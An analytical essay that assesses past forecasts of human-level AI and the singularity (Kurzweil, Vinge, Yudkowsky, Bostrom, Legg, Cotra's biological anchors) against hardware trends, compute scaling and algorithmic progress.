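Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2009, at 20 million billion calculations per second. The fastest in 2009 ran at less than a tenth of that speed, but he marked the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. *Newsweek* had called many of his predictions "wildly, laughably wrong", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up to Fact-Checking*, and he objected when a critic applied the phrase to this one. Both sides have a point. Supercomputer speeds grow tenfold in about three years, so a tenfold shortfall in speed amounts to a delay of about three years.

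He was more lenient about the next prediction, that idle computers on the Internet would together form supercomputers with the brain's capacity. He marked it simply "correct", although the largest such network he cited, Folding@home, ran at less than a fifth of his figure for the brain.

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and marked the prediction correct because manufacturers already stacked circuits in some image sensors and other specialised chips. Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, called them a niche product and cited a market forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory market even by 2015. Rennie has the better case, unless "commonly used" means only that people could buy them.

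**Displays in eyeglasses.** Kurzweil wrote that these "are also used". He marked the claim correct because some soldiers and consumers had them, and pointed out that he hadn't said they would be common. The software engineer marked it false because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999. The claim is true on Kurzweil's reading, but it predicted almost nothing new.

**Talking assistants.** Kurzweil expected people to do simple business by talking to animated characters on their computers. Armstrong rated this weakly true because Apple released Siri, its voice assistant, in October 2011, just inside his extended deadline. Several of his readers rated it false. Siri had no face, it ran only on the newest iPhone, and fewer than half of American teenagers had a smartphone.

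Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer, about $6,000 in 2019 money, would match the same estimate of the brain's computing power. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, found an expensive Apple desktop about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics cards are a fairer test, but the result depends on which estimate of the brain is used. Five of the $699 cards that reached Moravec's 1988 milestone in 2017 would together still be some 360 times too slow by the original estimate, but less than two times too slow by Kurzweil's lower 2024 estimate.

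### Splitting, dependence and the missing baseline

One of the volunteers raised a problem with splitting sentences into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for the passage even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

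Splitting can also lower his score. If he predicts a device and three ways people will use it, and nobody ever builds it, one mistake counts as four failures. The predictions about personal computers, supercomputers and networks of idle machines all depend on the trend in computing power, so they are not three independent tests of his judgement. A forecaster could write a thousand predictions about that trend and get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

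Easy predictions also raise the score. The volunteers' highest-rated statement for 2019 was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 expected great improvements, but it does not derive from the law of accelerating returns. Another prediction, that the brain has many specialised regions, was already well known when Kurzweil wrote it.

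Kurzweil's record needs to be compared with someone else's. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody could say how to calculate chance for statements like these. A random statement about the future is nearly always false, and an informed person in 1999 would have done much better than random. Rennie makes this kind of comparison for a prediction in Kurzweil's 1990 book that computers would become gateways to networks of information. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals for Minitel, a national online service, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

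Readers of the volunteer scorings suggested better tests. One was to give some judges a reversed version of each prediction, to see whether people would accept both. Another was to ask non-experts beforehand which predictions they believed. One reader, who had read the book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, offered to look for the copy.

The 86% means little without a baseline. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reports that a review of his own team's forecasts from the 1990s found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The total of 88% is slightly higher than Kurzweil's score. Futurists may simply tend to rate their own forecasts highly.

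### Did the late predictions come true later?

Some of the predictions have since come true. Phones now translate conversations and recognise their owners' faces, and manufacturers stack memory chips in layers. Kurzweil had counted the first two as correct for 2009, citing new phone apps and a few laptops, years before either technology worked well enough for most people to rely on it.

*Halfway to the Singularity* goes further and wrongly says the 2020 scoring revealed that many of the failed 2009 predictions had since come true. Armstrong only reported that others had suggested this, and his volunteers rated a different set of predictions. He proposed checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thinks.

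Scores should rise over time in any case, because a technology in wide use usually stays there. A prediction that something will become common can hardly fail if it has no deadline. Some predictions also come true for the wrong reasons. Cars now drive themselves, but they use their own sensors, as one of Armstrong's readers expected in 2012, and not the intelligent roads Kurzweil described. Two of the failed predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person.

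Armstrong did not break the scores down by field, so any comparison between fields rests on examples. A reader who had checked both sets of predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and neural networks support this. Neural networks were in wide use by 2019, which few people would have predicted in 1999, although the genetic algorithms he paired them with were not widely used. He also did well with narrow, measurable trends. For example, he had earlier forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

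Kurzweil's predictions about medicine were much less accurate. He expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019. In the United States it rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2019. He hedged on cancer. In the book he predicts only that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply will help to reduce cancer, but an imaginary visitor from the future tells him that such treatments have "eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer". He answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that.

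### What the scores say about 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's score fell from 42% for forecasts made ten years ahead to 24% for those made twenty years ahead. The comparison is rough because the judges and claims were different, but one would expect longer-range forecasts to do worse. His 2029 forecast looked thirty years ahead and his 2045 forecast forty. Nobody can turn these percentages into a probability for either date, because they average bold claims with trivial ones. They are better evidence that when Kurzweil is wrong about a technology, he usually expects it too soon.

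For 2029 this matters less than it once did, because people can now test the machines themselves and Kurzweil's record is best on software. The scorings are more useful as a warning to settle the terms in advance. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil describes a film he was making in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote that he would lose his bet with Kapor in that case, but that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

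His 2045 forecast is closer to the kinds of prediction he has got wrong. It requires devices that work safely inside the brain and large numbers of people who want them. The most similar claims on the 2019 list, about virtual touch and virtual presence, also depended on new equipment for the body and on people choosing to use it. Five of these claims were the only ones on the list on which all the volunteers agreed, and they rated all five false.

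## Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg on the same trend

Others besides Moravec and Kurzweil drew dates from the falling price of computing. Vinge gave a range of years, Bostrom calculated dates for both a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave probabilities. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the trend once machines did the research.

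### Vinge's window

Vinge thought technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways. Computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depend on hardware, and he based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, for which he cited *Mind Children*.

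Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He didn't show how he got those years from the curve, but they may be partly based on a workshop on building thinking machines that he described in the same essay. The computer company Thinking Machines held it in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

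It is odd for Vinge to be surprised by a date after 2030 if the hardware might not match the brain until 2032, especially since he expected the software to need hardware well beyond the brain's level.

Vinge also expected that, if the pessimists were right about neurons, the hardware trend would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would wake up and progress would end. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he still presented the singularity as the scenario in which exponential hardware growth continues for long enough.

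Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but the cause was heat, and computing kept getting cheaper. So the sign of failure Vinge described didn't appear. This supports his forecast only modestly, since hardware could improve for decades without producing a superhuman mind. Vinge died in 2024, and his forecast window has four years left. AI has surpassed people in parts of mathematics, but the singularity as he defined it hasn't happened yet.

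### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, argued with Robin Hanson on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Yudkowsky claimed that smarter beings would invent still smarter ones without limit. Hanson replied that each step might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to complete it. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that the machines wouldn't need to get smarter, because speed alone was enough.

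Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that programs as capable as those researchers then take over. After two years the programs have doubled the speed of computers, so they themselves run twice as fast. The next doubling takes them another two years of their own time, but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

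After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed and the programs run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start. At each doubling, therefore,

speed = 4 ÷ (4 − years elapsed)

which becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. This is the hyperbolic growth that Kurzweil rejected.

Two days later Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The statistician I. J. Good had already described the feedback in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", and he thought then that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Yudkowsky combined the feedback with a measured doubling time.

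The series depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work, the programs doing all of it, and no physical limit intervening. Its weakest assumption is that research consists entirely of thinking. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, and in that time someone would have to design and manufacture the new chips and move the programs onto them.

Suppose instead that three months of the original two years are spent on physical work that faster thinking can't speed up. The last column of the table shows the effect.

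| Doublings | Speed | Years elapsed, thinking only | Years elapsed, with physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 times | Just under 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 million times | Just under 4 | 8.5 |

The doublings now settle at three months each, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. But a millionfold gain still takes only eight and a half years, compared with forty at the human pace.

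Hanson returned to the argument two years later in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998), where he asked whose computing power determines how fast hardware improves. If all of humanity's computing power counts, including brains, hardware should have improved during the centuries when the population was growing, but for a long time it didn't. If only hardware researchers' computing power counts, doubling times should have shortened in proportion to the number of researchers, but he didn't think they had.

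Later evidence supports Hanson on the second point. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But rising research effort is a less serious problem for the series than physical delays. Spread over about 21 doublings, the increase means each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Programs whose speed doubles each time would easily outpace that growth, and the series would still add up to less than five years.

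In his reply, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Yudkowsky said he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, and he didn't defend it as a forecast. He said nothing justified assuming endless doublings or machines with exactly human abilities. He thought the truth would be more dramatic, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He wrote that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and he expected the singularity between an hour and a year after that.

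His essay's date for computers reaching human equivalence changed from around 2035, in the text that Hanson quoted in 1998, to 2021, in the version that Papworth quoted in 2005. The 2021 date is usually attached to the 1996 essay but seems to come from a revision. Adding four years to it gives infinite speed in 2025, which didn't happen. AI researchers hadn't replaced human ones in 2021, so the failure counts against using brain parity to date the start of the feedback, but it doesn't test the feedback itself.

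Yudkowsky has since disowned this way of dating the singularity. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and says that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. In 2021 he attacked brain-based forecasts in general in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. They decline to give a date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years.

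A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career and hasn't obviously learned from them. His 1998 claims are good evidence of the overconfidence. His refusal to give a date suggests that he learned something about timing, but it also leaves no forecast to check.

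### Bostrom's two brain estimates

Bostrom took his lower brain estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second, from Moravec's work on the retina. For the upper one he counted signals:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise.

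The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate. That gives 2004 if speed doubles every year and 2007 if it doubles every 18 months, though Bostrom wrote 2008 for the slower rate. For the upper estimate he gave 2015 and 2024. Those dates fit the unrounded estimate, which is just over 17 doublings away.

The periods Bostrom forecast for both hardware estimates have ended, and he was right about both. Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate in 2005. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ two years later. Summit cost about $200 million, or $130 million in 1997 money, which is roughly in line with the inflation-adjusted budget of $100 million that Bostrom suggested in 2000.

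He was a little lucky with the later dates. He had written that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so the upper estimate relied on a part of the trend he didn't trust. He was also wrong about software. He thought backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and that a learning rule closer to the brain's might do better. Engineers later built language models by scaling up backpropagation.

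In his abstract, Bostrom says he will outline a case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", a period that has not yet ended. In a 2008 postscript, he said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

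Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, partly because machines could copy skills from one another. He noted that even without better software, the same AI would think twice as fast once hardware doubled in speed 18 months later. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, this one didn't require the doubling time to shrink.

Readers tend to confuse forecasts about hardware with forecasts of the singularity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly once compiled a list of singularity predictions that gave Bostrom's date as 2004, which was Bostrom's earliest date for hardware at the lower estimate.

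### Legg's probabilities

Legg has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power would keep growing exponentially. He published a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, rather than a single year. According to Aigazine, the most likely year was about 2025, and the mean was about 2028 because the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

Legg's forecast dates from 2009, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI in Just 5 Years* reports that it was published at the end of 2011 and that Legg repeated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave it again in a December 2025 interview, telling the mathematician Hannah Fry that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

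In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

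Legg's opinion may have changed even though his forecast stayed the same for sixteen years, a consistency that admirers praise. Suppose his original distribution was log-normal, a common shape for waiting times, and started in 2010. With a peak in 2025 and an average in 2028, it reaches 50% in about 2027. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, so someone who had learned nothing else since 2010 would have moved the 50% point to about 2030 or 2031 and given AGI only about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2028. Legg still said 50%, which was more optimistic than his old curve implied. He may have thought recent progress justified this, or "minimal AGI" may be a lower bar than the one he first had in mind.

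Legg's forecast is still open, since current models do many but not all of the tasks in his definition. If 2028 passes without minimal AGI, that won't by itself show he was wrong, because he gave it a 50% chance.

### Do the forecasts confirm one another?

These writers borrowed a great deal from one another, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than if they had reached them separately. Vinge used Moravec's curve, and Moravec put a copy of Vinge's essay, *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, among the web pages for his own book. Bostrom took his lower brain estimate and his explanation of why AI had stagnated from Moravec, and thanked Hanson and Sandberg, two of Moravec's commentators. Kurzweil named Good and Vinge as forerunners in a summary of his book that a reader copied into *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (Molloy, 2001). Legg then took the trend from Kurzweil.

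Separate calculations tend to agree on the date because it depends only weakly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, made his own estimate in 2007, which he reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*. He multiplied neurons, connections and firing rates to get 10¹⁷ operations per second, then cut this to 10¹⁶ because the brain doesn't run at full capacity. A top personal computer performed about 10¹¹. At a gain of about 300 times per decade, cheap human-level hardware was twenty years away, in the late 2020s. Hall noted that Kurzweil had consistently said 2029.

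Hall compared this with two lower estimates. He put Moravec's at about 10^13.5, which the same rule reaches in ten years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing computers were already powerful enough. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates they lead to span only twenty years. Rough agreement on the 2020s is therefore weak evidence that anybody had measured the brain correctly.

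Bostrom's upper estimate is a partial exception, since he counted synapses instead of scaling up the retina, and his successful forecast about supercomputers is evidence for the hardware trend. But he and the others shared the more doubtful assumption that intelligent software would follow once the hardware was good enough. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, they will all look right, but it would be a mistake to count their forecasts as separate successes.

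Legg's forecast also differs from an outsider's because he helps run a laboratory that is trying to build AGI. According to Aigazine, he has advertised for a senior economist to study the economy after AGI arrives. He knows more than most forecasters about how the work is going, but he also has a stronger motive to believe it will succeed.

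## Whether compute scaling in the 2020s vindicated these forecasters

AI companies made their models far more capable in the 2020s largely by training them with more computing power, and some writers concluded that Moravec had been right. One was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who argued early on that neural networks would keep improving as they got bigger. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) refers to Moravec's "vindication" and calls his 1988 forecast of 10 teraops for $1,000 "remarkably accurate".

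"Vindicated" could mean any of four things:

- The hardware arrived on schedule.
- A shortage of computing power was the main thing holding AI back.
- Human-level AI arrives on the predicted date.
- It arrives by the route the forecasters expected.

The hardware claim is the easiest to judge. Moravec's $1,000 machine arrived thirteen years before his 2030 deadline, so calling his forecast "remarkably accurate" is a little generous, though AI forecasters seldom predict dates that are too late. Hardware prices are about eight years behind Kurzweil's 2001 curve. The other claims depend on what companies did with the hardware.

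### How models improve with training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of word pieces read

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion word pieces, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word piece falls smoothly as training compute grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more accurate version in 2022:

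error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of word pieces in its training text. The 1.69 is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The other two terms shrink as the model gets bigger and trains on more text. If engineers divide the computing well between model size and training text, ten times as much computing removes about 30% of the removable error.

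The return on added compute is slow but dependable, so companies could use small models to estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying to train it. Moravec argued from examples that AI improved when researchers got faster machines, but he could not say by how much.

However, the formula predicts only the error, not how low it must be before a model can write a working program, let alone do everything an educated person can. Extending the line therefore doesn't give a date for human-level AI without an assumption about where human level lies on it. Researchers have again used the brain as the basis for that assumption.

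### A brain's lifetime of computing

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, comes mainly from counting signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith got the range by allowing one to 100 operations for each signal. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

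Multiplying a brain's speed by the time it has spent learning gives a total that can be compared with the compute used to train a model. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to about 10²³ operations. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so that row relies on outside estimates.

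| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Operations in 30 years | Language model that used about as much or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 10²² | T5, 2019 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 10²³ | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 10²⁴ | PaLM, 2022 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 2025 |

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 500 times as many as a human brain would perform during a person's upbringing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and five times as many as it would perform at the top speed in Carlsmith's range.

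Brain estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000 therefore put this kind of parity between 2019 and 2025. The range is narrow because training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than a year and a half.

But it isn't clear what the date means. By Moravec's estimate, GPT-3 had about as much training as a thirty-year-old, yet it often failed at simple arithmetic. Three years earlier, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used roughly as much computing as GPT-3, and it could only play Go. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its trend because most of that computing went into simulated games. A system's abilities depend at least as much on what it learns from as on how many operations it performs.

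The older forecasters mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a mind rather than to train one. Running a language model turned out to take fairly little. GPT-3 needs about two operations per weight for each word piece. At ten word pieces a second, which is faster than people usually speak, it needs 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

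Moravec dated human-level AI by what an ordinary researcher could afford, but no ordinary researcher could have afforded to train GPT-3 or Grok 4. A $1,000 machine running continuously at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need a century to train GPT-3 and about 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

### How much of the growth came from cheaper computing

Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018, and divided the growth into three parts.

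| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The three rates multiply to a little under 4.2 because some models lack data on one or more of them.

Only the last row resembles the trend Moravec and Kurzweil extended, and the match is inexact because faster chips also cost more. Measuring computing per dollar is closer to their method. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5. Computing per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 1.43 a year.

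Over five years, training compute at that pace grows about 3,100-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of six, and extra spending for a factor of about 525. On a logarithmic scale, more than three quarters of the growth came from spending, which none of the forecasts based on price curves predicted. Even Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which was much too optimistic about prices, gives only a 44-fold increase between 2020 and 2025.

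Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These figures cover serving customers as well as training.

In 1974, Moravec proposed a plan for AI with spending on the scale of the Apollo program, but he later decided that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He was right for about thirty years, until companies found that a big enough model could earn money. His 1974 plan was closer to what happened, though it was decades too early. Kurzweil did include growing budgets, but in his 2005 calculation world spending on computers doubled only every seven and a half years.

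A trend that depends on spending is also more fragile than one in prices. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that waits for better chips and methods can start later and still finish first. Robin Hanson made much the same point to Moravec in 1998. Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening, unless companies compensate with more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2.

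### Better algorithms

Engineers also learned to get more from each operation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in actual compute, it makes "effective" training compute grow about 14-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a seventh of that growth in logarithmic terms.

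The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall must have other causes. Better algorithms are one, but companies also train small models to imitate large ones, and competition can push prices down without any technical progress. Roodman's figure is therefore a poor measure of algorithmic progress alone.

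### Was computing power the main constraint?

Moravec's quarrel with McCarthy was about whether the computers of the time were good enough, so these figures don't necessarily count against him, even though better algorithms contributed far more than cheaper chips. One way to test whether those computers were good enough is to imagine sending today's knowledge back to that time.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second and would have taken more than 6,000 years to train GPT-3. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months since 2020, today's methods would reduce that to about 13 years, though the resulting model would now be obsolete. A PDP-10 from the 1970s, at a million operations per second, would take about 20 million years even with today's methods. These estimates understate the difficulty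 because both machines also had far too little memory.

For the only method that has produced a broadly capable machine, Moravec was right that computers were too slow, and McCarthy was wrong by an enormous margin. Nobody can rule out an undiscovered theory that would have made McCarthy right.

It is harder to show that researchers in 1998 would have succeeded with the hardware of 2026. They had backpropagation and the newly introduced LSTM, the best network of the time for handling text. Google researchers did not introduce the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The transformer's advantage was modest for small models and grew with training compute.

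Many other improvements seem to work this way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls them scale-dependent, meaning that they help little or even do some harm in small models and help more as training compute grows. Davidson asks whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, and guesses that scale dependence has only a small effect on the answer. It matters more for the older dispute, because researchers with slow machines could have tried some of these ideas and reasonably rejected them. This supports Moravec's argument that slow computers held back trial and error.

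Nobody can cleanly divide the credit for AI progress in the 2020s between hardware and ideas, because some of the ideas are useful only on big machines. The forecasters' charts also left out text. Language models needed trillions of words in digital form, which people had written and put online for other reasons. Kurzweil expected machines to read the world's literature, but neither he nor Moravec treated the supply of text as something that could delay the progress they forecast.

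Computing power was therefore necessary for progress in AI, and was probably the tightest constraint for most of the field's history. Moravec deserves credit for holding this view when most of his field rejected it. The stronger claim, that software would keep up with the available hardware, has much less support.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revived hardware extrapolation in a long draft report on "biological anchors". Where Moravec had forecast when a machine could run at the speed of a brain, she forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several quantities from biology to guess how much computing the training would take.

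| Anchor | What it counts | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing while it grows up | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short | Training a brain-sized network that learns within seconds or minutes how well it did | 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10³³ |
| Neural network, long | The same, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁶ |
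| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Evolution | All the computing in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra assumed that the networks in the middle rows would learn as machines do, from a vast number of examples, so they need far more computing than a child does. The longer a network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, the more computing each example takes. She gave about two thirds of her weight to these three rows and only 5% to the lifetime anchor.

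She then projected how soon these requirements could be met, based on the price of computing, the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run, and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, partly because she thought AI that could speed up AI research might be transformative even if it couldn't do everything else.

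Two of her three inputs have held up very well. She assumed that computing per dollar would double every two and a half years, which is close to what happened. She also expected someone to spend a billion dollars on a single training run by 2025. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so after two doublings a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Some of this close match must be luck, but none of the older forecasts came near it, because they didn't account for spending on training.

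The weak input in Cotra's forecast was algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, or about a fourfold saving between 2020 and 2025. If the requirement halved every eight months, the saving over the same period would be about 180-fold.

This error changes the dates a great deal. With the larger saving, Grok 4 had the equivalent of about 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency. If effective training compute kept growing 14-fold a year from there, it would pass the short anchor in 2026 and the medium one around 2029. The second date is also Kurzweil's, but that match means little, because reaching the medium anchor by then would require spending about 80 times as much on one run as in 2025, and the calculation assumes that the eight-month halving continues.

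The anchors are harder to check than the inputs. Models now finish some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, although they were trained mostly on predicting text and on much shorter problems. This suggests that long tasks may not require the very large training runs in the long row, which favours the lower anchors. But the lifetime anchor on its own was too low. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2021, and the world has not yet changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

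### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, which attributed the disputed date of 2010 to Moravec, was aimed mainly at Cotra. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. A forecast is unreliable if even one of the three is unknown.

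Yudkowsky thinks brains and machines use computing too differently for the brain to be a good guide to how much a machine mind needs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do billions of things at once, while a chip can do billions one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the other way round, so some jobs that take neurons a huge number of operations should take a chip far fewer. He was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind that used fewer operations than a brain.

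He compared computing speed to power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts long ago, but nobody thinks human-level AI should have arrived then. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers match the brain's operations per second.

Comparing operations to watts weakens the forecasters' argument less than it seems to. More training compute improves a neural network at a rate researchers can measure, whereas more electricity doesn't improve a computer's programs. Operations are therefore a more relevant quantity than watts, even if the brain's total is the wrong threshold.

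Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in 2021 that he used the anchors mainly to set bounds. If as much computing as all of evolution used would probably be enough to build human-level AI, and people will probably be able to afford that much this century, then human-level AI is likely this century, whatever the route. Yudkowsky's argument that machines could need much less computing than brains doesn't weaken that upper bound, though it does undermine a median of 2050, which Yudkowsky thought was probably too late.

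He has been right about that so far, given how far Cotra moved her own date in two years. The argument from differences also has good support. GPT-3 read several hundred times, perhaps a thousand times, as many words as a person is likely to hear or read by thirty and learned less from them, so a quantity that treats the two kinds of learning as interchangeable can't be precise.

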